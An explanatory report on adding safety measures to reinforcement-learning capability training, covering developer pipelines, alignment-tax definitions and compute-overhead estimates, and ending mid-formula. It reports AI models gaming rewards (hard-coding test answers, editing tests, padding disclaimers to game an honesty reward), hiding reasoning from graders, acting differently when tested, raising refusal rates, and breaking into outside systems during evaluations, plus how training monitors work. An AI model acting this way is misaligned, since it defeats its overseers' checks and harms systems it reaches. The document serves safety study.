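# Safety measures inside capability training: costs, incentives and team responsibility

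## What does it mean to build safety into capability training?

A large language model gets its abilities in stages. A developer first trains a neural network to predict a very large body of text, then turns the result into an assistant. The second stage, called post-training, now relies heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Capability RL is RL whose score measures success at tasks such as coding, mathematics or tool use.

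Capability RL can change more than a model's skills. For example, the model may become less honest about its own work, or more willing to depart from its instructions when a task is hard. This kind of unintended change is called value drift. Developers can try to prevent it during capability RL, or correct it afterwards in a final alignment stage, which is a separate round of safety and behaviour training. Building safety into capability training means doing at least some of this work during capability RL.

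### From raw text to a released model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and timings for its training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of the network. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining followed, in runs of 100 billion tokens, on data richer in code, mathematics and worked reasoning. A brief phase of training on long documents then completed the base model. The word "midtraining" has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and on more specialised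 text.

Post-training of the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked examples of good answers. The next stage was preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last was RL, much of it with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the result. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, for a total of about 56. Ettinger and colleagues later ran the RL stage for longer and got a stronger model, and this kind of gain is much of the attraction of capability RL. Commercial developers seldom publish a breakdown like this, and theirs may look quite different.

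Olmo 3 Think's training sequence ends with RL. A developer who wants a final alignment stage adds it after that, then runs release tests, which check the finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. These tests can miss problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security evaluations. It later conceded that it had found no warning of misalignment that severe in its pre-release auditing.

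### One step of reinforcement learning

A single step of capability RL goes roughly as follows. The software gives the model a task and samples several attempts, say eight. A grader gives each attempt a reward r. In a common version of the method, the software then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own, which leaves a number called the advantage:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_8) / 8

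Finally, the software changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A training run repeats this over a great many tasks.

Suppose the task is to write a function, and the grader runs unit tests, which are automatic checks that the function returns the right output for given inputs. An attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Two of the eight attempts solve the problem properly. A third passes by storing the expected output for each test input, so it would fail on any other input. The remaining five fail. The average reward is 3/8, so all three passing attempts have an advantage of 5/8, and the update reinforces the stored list as strongly as the proper solutions.

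The problem is worse when the task is broken. If a mistake in the tests means that no correct function can pass, the stored list may be the only attempt that earns any reward. Its advantage is then 7/8 and that of every other attempt is −1/8, so training encourages cheating and discourages even an attempt in which the model pointed out that the tests were wrong.

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. The coding examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) include modifying unit tests, skipping them and hard-coding the answers.

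Rewarding this attempt can affect the model's values because the update changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, and several lessons fit the attempt equally well. The model might learn to store the answers for this function, or it might learn to satisfy the checker regardless of what the user wanted, which would earn reward on many more tasks. A reward that depends only on the result cannot distinguish between these two lessons.

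Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mild case. During the RL run for a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments that did mention one. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more serious case, in which a model that researchers had deliberately trained on hackable tasks later carried out simulated cyberattacks for the sake of a score.

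### Where a safety measure can sit

Before RL, a developer can try to give the model good dispositions and hope that they last. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that choose the aligned action, a second on as many documents about systems that choose the misaligned one, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and capability RL with no safety training.

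On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. On agentic tests, where a model acts over many steps, their average scores did not differ significantly. So the early measure, at least in this form, mostly lost its effect. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and suggests that other data or an earlier insertion point might work better. The experiment also suggests that capability RL doesn't always make values worse, since alignment scores rose during RL on all but one of the chat evaluations.

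Developers can build safety into capability training by choosing reinforcement learning (RL) environments carefully and repairing faulty ones. An RL environment packages a task with its tools and grader so that a model can attempt it many times. Anthropic found that environments where a model can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. When the company reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Human error was partly responsible for weaknesses in the process, since reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automatic flags as false alarms.

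Developers can build safety into the reward by having the grader score conduct as well as results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They also recommend that automated graders never see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Models can hack a safety reward like any other. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers.

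One way to build safety into capability training is interleaving, which means mixing safety tasks with capability tasks in the same batches or in alternating stages. Developers hope that the model then never goes long without practising the behaviour they want to keep. The choice of safety tasks matters a lot. At the time of Claude 4, most of Anthropic's alignment training consisted of chat conversations with rewards based on human preferences, and it included no agentic tool use. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that this had been enough for models that mostly chat but did not carry over to models that act with tools.

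**In a KL penalty.** The developer can subtract from the reward a term that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one that entered RL. Training then maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the current model, π_ref the reference, KL a measure of how far their output probabilities differ, and β the strength of the penalty. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, treats the penalty as a budget for movement. For a small shift δ in the model's internal representations, KL is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F records how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of change. Doubling a small shift thus roughly quadruples the penalty. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference, whether it brings better code or worse values, so a strong one may slow learning along with drift.

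Developers can build safety into a training run by **monitoring** the model while it trains. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered system in which lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more compute-intensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise the company expects them to pause the activity. If monitoring finds bad behaviour, the developer can also return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and resume training from there with corrected environments.

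Safety training can come in a final stage, after capability RL, so that no later capability training can overwrite it. But it then has to deal with whatever RL has already taught the model, and the developer first has to notice what that is, which can be hard. For example, the model that Qi and colleagues trained looked aligned in evaluations with no clear grader to satisfy.

### Shaping the model and containing it

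Most of these measures aim to change how the model tends to behave. Monitoring by itself doesn't change the model's weights, and neither does containment. Containment restricts what a model can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet connection. OpenAI uses both kinds of measures. It explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that alignment matters more as a model gains wider access.

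The measures therefore differ in the resources they need and in how they affect a model's abilities. A monitor that only observes a model cannot make it worse at mathematics, but it uses computation for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computation a model uses to generate its output. Containment takes engineering time, and it may indirectly reduce some abilities if training excludes tasks that need the live internet. A measure that changes the weights may need very little extra computation but still reduce some of the model's skills.

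Monitoring influences what a model learns when it affects the reward. If a detector ends an attempt and the attempt then scores zero, RL will favour attempts that the detector misses. Anthropic modified the detector in its RL environments to avoid creating this incentive.

### Three costs, and what "alignment tax" means

*Compute overhead* is the extra computation that a safety measure needs, as a share of the computation the run would use without it. OpenAI's 20% is instead a share of the monitored inference alone. A training run also uses computation to update the weights, so the share of the whole run is presumably lower.

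*Capability tax* is the loss of task performance that a measure causes. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed expressing it in computation in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). If a safer model needs T% more computation at the time of use to regain its old score, the tax is T%. Having to generate two answers every time and keep the better one would be a tax of 100%. The tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

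*Delay* is the calendar time that a measure adds before release. More effort does not always mean more delay. Repairing environments during pretraining may not move the release date at all, whereas pausing an RL run for a week adds about a week. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and producing it could itself cause delay. Experience can shorten delays. Leike recalls that the alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, and that by 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three, largely by reusing data and code.

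The literature often groups these costs as the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", but definitions differ. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, extra compute and decreased performance. Leike covers a similar range but splits it into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes, and AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a parallel division into performance, cost and date. Young counts only lost capability and defines the tax rate as a number between 0, where a model can become safer with no effect on its abilities, and 1, where any change in safety also changes some ability.

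The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. A monitoring system that uses a fifth more computation and changes no weights has no alignment tax in Young's sense but a substantial one in the Alignment Forum's. Similarly, a claim that a method is "tax-free" may mean only that benchmark scores held up, not that the method required no extra compute or development time. Researcher time is hard to classify under any scheme. Leike includes it in the development tax, but it is neither compute nor capability, and it counts as a delay only if the release has to wait for it.

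All three costs are also hard to measure. Each is the difference between a run with the safety measure and one without it, and a developer has little reason to train a frontier model twice to make that comparison. The available numbers therefore tend to come from smaller experiments or the developer's own estimates.

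## How do developers combine safety and capability training today?

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the fullest accounts of their training, often in a technical report released with the weights. Some train reasoning first and add general behaviour, including safety, near the end. Others train everything in a single RL stage, or train several specialist models and combine them into one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used all of these arrangements since the start of 2025, so its reports are useful for comparing them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about the order of their training stages, though they have published a fair amount about individual methods.

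### Reasoning first, general behaviour late

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experiment in almost pure capability RL. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for following a fixed format. During training, the model's accuracy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But this model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which the rewards had not covered.

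DeepSeek therefore built the main model, R1, in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable worked solutions, which developers call a cold start, and then ran RL on reasoning problems. Next it sampled many answers from that model, kept the correct ones, and used them in a second round of supervised fine-tuning. That round had about 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek added its safety reward in the last stage, another RL run of 1,700 steps.

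DeepSeek trained a separate model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, using 106,000 prompts with labelled responses, and used it for the safety reward. Another reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, scored helpfulness. DeepSeek scored the answers to each general prompt for either safety or helpfulness, depending on which set the prompt belonged to. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas OpenAI now recommends keeping the reasoning away from automated graders.

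DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. If it kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions per step, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, including some reasoning problems. DeepSeek kept the period short because it found that longer training against learned preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks.

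The limit here seems to have been the quality of the grader rather than compute. A program that compares a number with the right answer is hard to exploit, even over thousands of steps, but a neural network that estimates whether a response looks safe is easier to exploit, and RL gives the model many chances to learn how. This makes it harder to start safety training earlier in RL, because the safety reward has to stay reliable for as long as the developer uses it.

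R1's KL penalty probably gave little protection against slow drift. DeepSeek set its strength β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited movement between replacements but not total drift from the model that entered RL.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models. After a cold start, Alibaba ran reasoning RL on only 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to answer with or without extended reasoning. General RL came last, with separate scoring criteria for more than 20 kinds of task. Its stated aim was to improve capabilities and stability across many situations, and the skills it targeted included instruction following.

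Alibaba was concerned that the fine-tuning round might damage what the models had learned in reasoning RL, so it had the model generate reasoning examples, filtered them, and mixed them with the new material for that round. A developer could similarly protect values by including examples of the model's earlier good conduct whenever it trains the model on something new. Alibaba presents this as a way to protect performance, so its report is not evidence of how well the technique would protect values.

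Alibaba trained its smaller models by distillation instead of the four stages, which took only a tenth of the GPU hours. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a stronger "teacher". Anything the large models learned about conduct in the general RL stage therefore reached the smaller ones only through imitation.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Xiaomi's MiMo 7B also followed the R1 recipe. The book accurately describes R1's last stage as mixed RL, since training on reasoning problems continued alongside the general ones. Qwen3's last stage also partly targeted capabilities, so neither R1 nor Qwen3 ended with a stage devoted only to alignment.

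### Everything in one RL stage

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had switched to a single RL stage that merges reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). DeepSeek says it did this because training in successive stages commonly leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills or behaviour as it learns something else.

It may help to write the training objective as

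J = (1 − λ) · J_capability + λ · J_alignment

where λ is the share of training that goes to alignment prompts. While λ is zero, nothing in the objective resists a change for the worse in the model's conduct, provided that the change does not lower its task scores. In a mixed stage, λ is above zero throughout. A change that helps with coding but makes the model less honest then loses some reward on the honesty prompts in the same run. In a sequential pipeline, λ is zero at first and rises near the end, so the late stage has to repair any damage and may overwrite some skills as it does so.

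Before the mixed stage, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, alongside work on writing and question answering. Each specialist started from the same base model and had its own large RL run. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. A model trained on these examples scored slightly below the specialists, and the later RL closed the gap.

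In the mixed stage, DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward results on reasoning and agent tasks, penalised excessive length and rewarded keeping to one language. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model, a language model that judges each answer against criteria written for that prompt. The stage ran for thousands of steps, so the model being trained was optimised against this grader for much longer than R1 was against its preference rewards. Specific criteria may be harder to game than a single learned safety score, but they are still open to gaming, as Anthropic's honesty reward was.

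The case for merging the stages rests largely on DeepSeek's experience. DeepSeek describes the benefit as balanced performance across domains, but its account includes no comparison run that used the same data in separate stages. It is also unclear whether merging protects honesty or restraint. DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, using only reasoning data in RL. Comparing how this variant and the main model behave could give a rough idea of what the alignment portion contributes, though their training also differed in other ways, including the length penalty.

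DeepSeek also found that different domains benefit from KL penalties of different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could give better results. A developer who applies this finding will loosen the penalty in the domains where it trains capabilities hardest, and will then rely more on the alignment prompts to preserve the model's values.

### Specialists combined by distillation

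*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists but drops the mixed RL stage. Each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then RL, with prompts and rewards for its own domain. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties. It then combines the specialists by on-policy distillation.

In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from answers it writes, rather than imitating a teacher model's text as in ordinary distillation. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. A common version minimises KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) on the student's own text. This corrects the student in the situations it reaches, including those that follow from its own mistakes. It also provides a signal at every token, while the RL described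 earlier gives one score for a whole attempt.

Distillation has no reward of its own, so good conduct has to come from the specialist teachers or from earlier fine-tuning. One advantage is that the developer can inspect a faulty specialist and retrain it without retraining all the others. But a coding specialist that has learned to cheat on tests could pass the habit on, and distillation has no separate safety reward to discourage it. It can also be unclear which teacher to use when a task crosses domains. If a coding task calls for a judgement about harm, for example, a coding specialist may be the wrong model to copy.

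Developers can also use distillation between supervised fine-tuning and RL. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this order for Alibaba's models for text, images and video, with a stronger model as the teacher. Alibaba divides the RL into a reasoning part and a general part and says that RL serves both performance and alignment. Because RL comes last, it can still correct undesirable behavior that the student has copied from the teacher.

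| Pipeline | Where safety enters | Reward or data | What follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second RL stage | Safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts | No further training stage |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report*, largest models | Presumably in general RL, the last of four stages | Separate criteria for over 20 kinds of task | Distillation into smaller models |
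| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Throughout one RL stage, alongside reasoning and agent tasks | Language model that grades each general prompt against its own criteria | No further training stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Presumably through fine-tuning or the specialists | Prompts and rewards specific to each domain | On-policy distillation into one model |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was applying its core alignment techniques across more stages of training in RL runs on its most capable models. Two developments had prompted a wider review of its safeguards. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

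In the announcement, OpenAI says it is improving its reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across tasks and environments. It is also training models to be more honest about their actions, abilities and limitations, and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight. Finally, it is adding training on behaviour that could cause harm when a model interacts with outside systems. The work on reward models matters most for capability RL because it can affect the score on an ordinary coding task, while the additional training changes which tasks the model trains on.

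In a later post on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it has made its alignment requirements stricter throughout a model's lifecycle and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The wording implies that it previously applied the core techniques at fewer stages, but OpenAI does not name the old stages or the new ones. These are the company's own descriptions, and outsiders have little way to check them.

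Anthropic reports that it now uses alignment training environments, which are RL environments meant to improve a model's conduct. Its alignment training in the Claude 4 period was mostly chat-based. It found evidence that the new environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward seeking. Its alignment training and RL teams are also working together to improve environments, so safety work extends to the capability tasks.

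Much of that work is quality control. Anthropic reviews its environments automatically before and during training runs. In spring 2026, during a freeze on changes to the production environments, it introduced a common specification for rewards and environments. It also required every repaired environment to pass certification again before entering another run.

One of the faults that led to this overhaul was accidental training on a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes its answer. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but it found that several misconfigurations had caused it in a fraction of its runs. Even an accurate published description of a developer's policy may therefore be a poor guide to a particular run, unless someone checks the software and the data that went through it.

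### Rewarding beneficial traits during RL

OpenAI ran the most detailed experiment on mixing alignment into an ordinary RL run. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small amount of training on good behaviour would improve a model's conduct in situations unlike the training data. Earlier work had found the reverse effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.

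The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model write realistic conversations to test each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law, business and engineering. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP tour in 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. It limits any necessary update to a few charging robots, with a way to reverse it. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, so the grader could reward careful help instead of a flat refusal.

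One experiment compared two models trained from the same starting model with the same amount of compute. The first was trained on 95% standard RL data and 5% trait data, and the baseline on only standard data. The comparison is useful because the trait data replaced other training instead of adding to it. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model's average trait score was 0.607, against 0.406 for the baseline.

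The researchers also tested both models on 53 independently constructed evaluations, on topics such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three regressions were statistically significant. The trait model did not score lower than the baseline on any reported capability test.

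A narrower version of the experiment gives stronger evidence that the effect spreads. Here, the 5% consisted only of health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour, yet the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks designed to elicit reward hacking, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less hacking. However, its 3.7-point gain on one general test of misalignment could easily have been chance.

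### What caused the improvement?

To test whether the new conversations were enough by themselves, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. So a developer cannot assume that prompts about ethical or risky situations alone will improve a model's values. The behavior the grader rewards in those situations seems to matter a great deal.

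Refusals do not account for most of the trait model's benefit, although it refused more often than the baseline. When the researchers compared only questions that neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Across the alignment evaluations, it refused in 23.9% of cases, against 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, its refusal rate nearly doubled but stayed low, rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. The extra refusals are still a drawback for users, and a developer who mixed in more trait data would want to monitor them.

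A harder worry is that the model learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real user traffic, which looks less like a test. The trait model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The whole effect therefore probably does not depend on artificial test questions. The smaller gain could mean that part of it does, or that the evaluations based on real traffic measure different things. The researchers accept that the model's awareness of being evaluated may still contribute.

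They also tested whether the good behaviour would survive harmful prompts and fine-tuning. A prompt telling the models to act as a harmful medical adviser reduced the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119. When they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the trait model lost 0.08 points on a general misalignment evaluation and the comparison model lost 0.36.

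If the fine-tuning result holds up, it matters for the order of training stages, because alignment training inside RL might make good conduct harder for later training to remove. But the comparison model in this test had received no RL, so the extra durability may come from RL in general. RL might also make bad traits just as hard to remove.

The study describes an experimental training mix, not the one used for a released model. In their summary, however, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that OpenAI includes health data across its training stages, and that models trained on a lot of it do especially well on alignment evaluations. This fits the experiment, but those models may differ in many other ways. It is also unclear whether a 5% share would be enough in a much longer production run, where new ways of earning reward have more time to emerge during capability training.

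### Reasoning from a written specification

Deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method introduced by Guan and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to reason explicitly through a written safety specification before it answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the training as combining supervised learning and RL, both guided by the specification.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space and the largest files belong to a colleague. A model trained this way should recall the rule about irreversible actions that affect other people, work out that it applies, and ask before deleting anything. Developers hope that a model that can apply the rules to an unfamiliar case will do better than one that has only learned which requests to refuse. Guan and colleagues found that models trained this way generalised better to safety scenarios unlike those in training.

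The RL part fits easily into a capability run. It needs a prompt, the model's attempt, and a grader that can check the attempt against the specification, which together make up an ordinary RL environment, so a developer can put these prompts in the same batches as coding problems. Under OpenAI's current guidelines, the grader would see the answer but not the reasoning, so the model would earn reward for reasoning well about the rules only if that led to a better answer. This reduces the incentive to recite the rules for show, but developers also can't tell from the reward whether the model reached a good answer for the intended reason.

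Trait training also uses written criteria, but the criteria are specific to each conversation, and the aim is to reinforce broad tendencies. Deliberative alignment gives the model an explicit set of rules to reason from. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, the model criticises and revises its own outputs according to written principles, and AI feedback then reinforces those principles. Jagadeesh and colleagues regard trait training and deliberative alignment as complementary, and there is no obvious reason a developer could not use both in one RL run.

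### The missing proportions

None of these accounts gives the alignment share λ for a production model with a mixed RL stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 agent tasks by type, but gives no share for human alignment in its mixed stage. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number of steps with safety and helpfulness rewards, but not how many of the prompts in those steps concerned safety. OpenAI's 5% comes from an experiment in which the main variants all used the same share, so the results can't show whether 1% would have been enough, or whether 20% would have brought further gains or just more refusals.

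Anthropic does not state how many of its environments are for alignment or when it adds them to a run. Outsiders also don't know the order of training stages at either company, so they can't tell how much capability RL takes place before the first safety reward or after the last one.

Even if a developer published λ, readers could not tell from it alone how much the safety prompts affect the model, because the same share of prompts can have very different effects. The advantage formula given earlier, which DeepSeek also used for V3.2, shows why. If four of eight attempts at a safety prompt score 0.6 and four score 0.7, their advantages are −0.05 and +0.05. If four of eight attempts at a coding task pass and four fail, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Other things being equal, the coding task then contributes ten times as much to the weight update.

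R1's version also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the advantages −1 and +1 in both examples, so the two prompts count equally. A technical choice that seems unrelated to safety can therefore change the weight of alignment in training.

Alignment prompts may also lose their influence as the model improves. If all eight attempts receive the same safety score, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. So a fixed 5% share could have a large effect early in a run and very little later, unless the developer keeps finding cases that the model still handles badly. It would help outsiders to know what share of RL compute goes to alignment prompts and how often those prompts still produce attempts with different scores. A developer could publish both numbers without revealing its environments.

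## How much extra compute do safety measures in training need?

A developer that adopted most of the measures described so far might need roughly 20% to 40% more compute for a capability RL run. This is a crude estimate based mostly on assumed inputs, because developers publish very little about how much compute these measures use. The main exception is OpenAI's estimate for monitoring. The formulas below are more reliable than the totals, and readers with better numbers can use them in place of the assumed inputs.

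### Counting the cost of a run

An RL run without safety measures uses its compute mainly to generate attempts and update the weights. Let g be the share used for generation, also called inference, and u the share used for updates, so that g + u = 1. The examples here assume g = 0.7 and u = 0.3. Generation tends to take a lot of compute because the model writes one token at a time, which makes poor use of the hardware.

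A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses it to estimate the compute used in past training. About two of the six operations go to the forward pass, in which the network reads the text and computes its output probabilities. The other four go to working out how to change the weights. Reading a finished attempt therefore takes about a third as much compute as learning from it. If the network doing the reading is as large as the model in training, the reading takes u/3 of the run's compute, or 10% when u is 0.3.

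### The reference model

To apply a KL penalty, the software runs each attempt through the reference model in a single forward pass. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the same size, so

overhead = u/3

or about 10% in the example. The software can't do this work in advance, since the model writes new attempts at every step. The frozen copy also takes up memory.

A KL penalty needs the same extra compute whether it is weak or strong. DeepSeek-R1's penalty was very weak but needed the same forward pass as a strong one, so a developer saves the compute only by dropping the penalty altogether. Developers also use KL penalties to keep training stable, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole 10% to safety.

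### Safety judges

A judge is a model that reads an attempt and scores its conduct. Its overhead is roughly

overhead = q · s · (u/3 + g · v)

where q is the share of attempts it grades, s is its size relative to the model in training, and v is the length of its written verdict relative to the attempt. The u/3 term is the cost of reading and g · v is the cost of writing.

If a judge a fifth of the model's size grades every attempt and writes verdicts a twentieth as long as the attempts, the overhead is 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.035), or about 3%. A judge as large as the model would add 13.5%. Letting the judge reason at length before scoring would add more, while hiding the model's reasoning from it, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend, would give it less to read. On general tasks, the developer often needs a judge for quality anyway, and adding a few safety criteria to its instructions may require very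 little extra compute.

Training the judge can take much less compute than using it. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, the judge was a reward model with six billion parameters that learned from about 33,000 prompts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* multiplies 6 operations by 6 billion parameters, 33,000 examples and 2,048 tokens per example, which gives 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than pretraining took.

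### Safety tasks in the batch

If a developer adds safety tasks to a run,

overhead = (n_s · c_s) / (n_c · c_c)

where n_s and n_c are the numbers of safety and capability tasks and c_s and c_c are their average costs. Five safety tasks for every hundred capability tasks add 5% if both kinds cost the same, but they often won't. A chat prompt about a risky request may need a few hundred tokens, whereas an agentic coding task may need tens of thousands. If the safety attempts are a tenth as long, the same five tasks add only about 0.5%.

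Chat-based alignment training seems to need little compute for what it achieves, but Anthropic's experience with tool-using models suggests that chat-based tasks may not teach the right thing. Realistic agentic safety tasks probably need about as much compute as the capability tasks they resemble.

A developer can also replace capability tasks with safety tasks and keep the total compute constant, as OpenAI did in its experiment with 5% trait data. This adds no compute but may reduce the model's performance.

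### Reviewing environments and testing checkpoints

Automated review of environments depends on the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. If one review costs as much as r attempts, and the model attempts each task K times during the run, then

overhead = r/K

For example, if training uses each task four times with eight attempts each time, K is 32, and a review that uses as much compute as one attempt adds about 3%. The extra compute per run falls if the developer reuses the environments, and rises if the developer repeats the review during training, as Anthropic does, to catch exploits that only a stronger model would find.

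Testing a checkpoint requires generation but no weight updates. With E checkpoints, b test attempts on each, and A attempts in the whole training run,

overhead = g · E · b / A

Twenty checkpoints with 5,000 safety attempts each, in a run of 2.5 million attempts, add about 3%.

The right value of b depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to find. A developer needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs with probability p. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, that is about 30,000 attempts, six times as many as in the example. This assumes the test situations are as likely to provoke the behaviour as real ones.

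OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes several kinds of test, which probably need very different amounts of compute. Fixed evaluations are the simplest. OpenAI also has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. For agentic tasks, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, so the developer has to run two models at once. The most open-ended method uses auditor agents, which modify tasks and environments, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt to make it misbehave. OpenAI says it gives these agents "considerable compute" but doesn't provide a figure. Such a search has no obvious end, so the amount of compute it uses depends largely on how much the developer allots.

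### Monitoring the run

To convert OpenAI's August 2026 estimate, roughly 20% of the monitored inference, into a share of the run, let m be the cost of monitoring relative to the inference it covers, and w the monitored inference as a share of the run:

overhead = m · w

If OpenAI's 20% figure applies and the system monitors all generation, monitoring adds 0.20 × 0.70, or 14%, to compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

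OpenAI notes that the extra compute needed varies substantially between workloads. Its August rules required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Before that, it focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and left some other training and inference with tools unmonitored.

The August system kept the cost down by running only its lightweight detectors, called activation classifiers, at every token. The automated investigators saw only suspicious cases, and used progressively more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The cost of such a system is approximately

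m = c₀ + p₁ · c₁ + p₂ · c₂ + …

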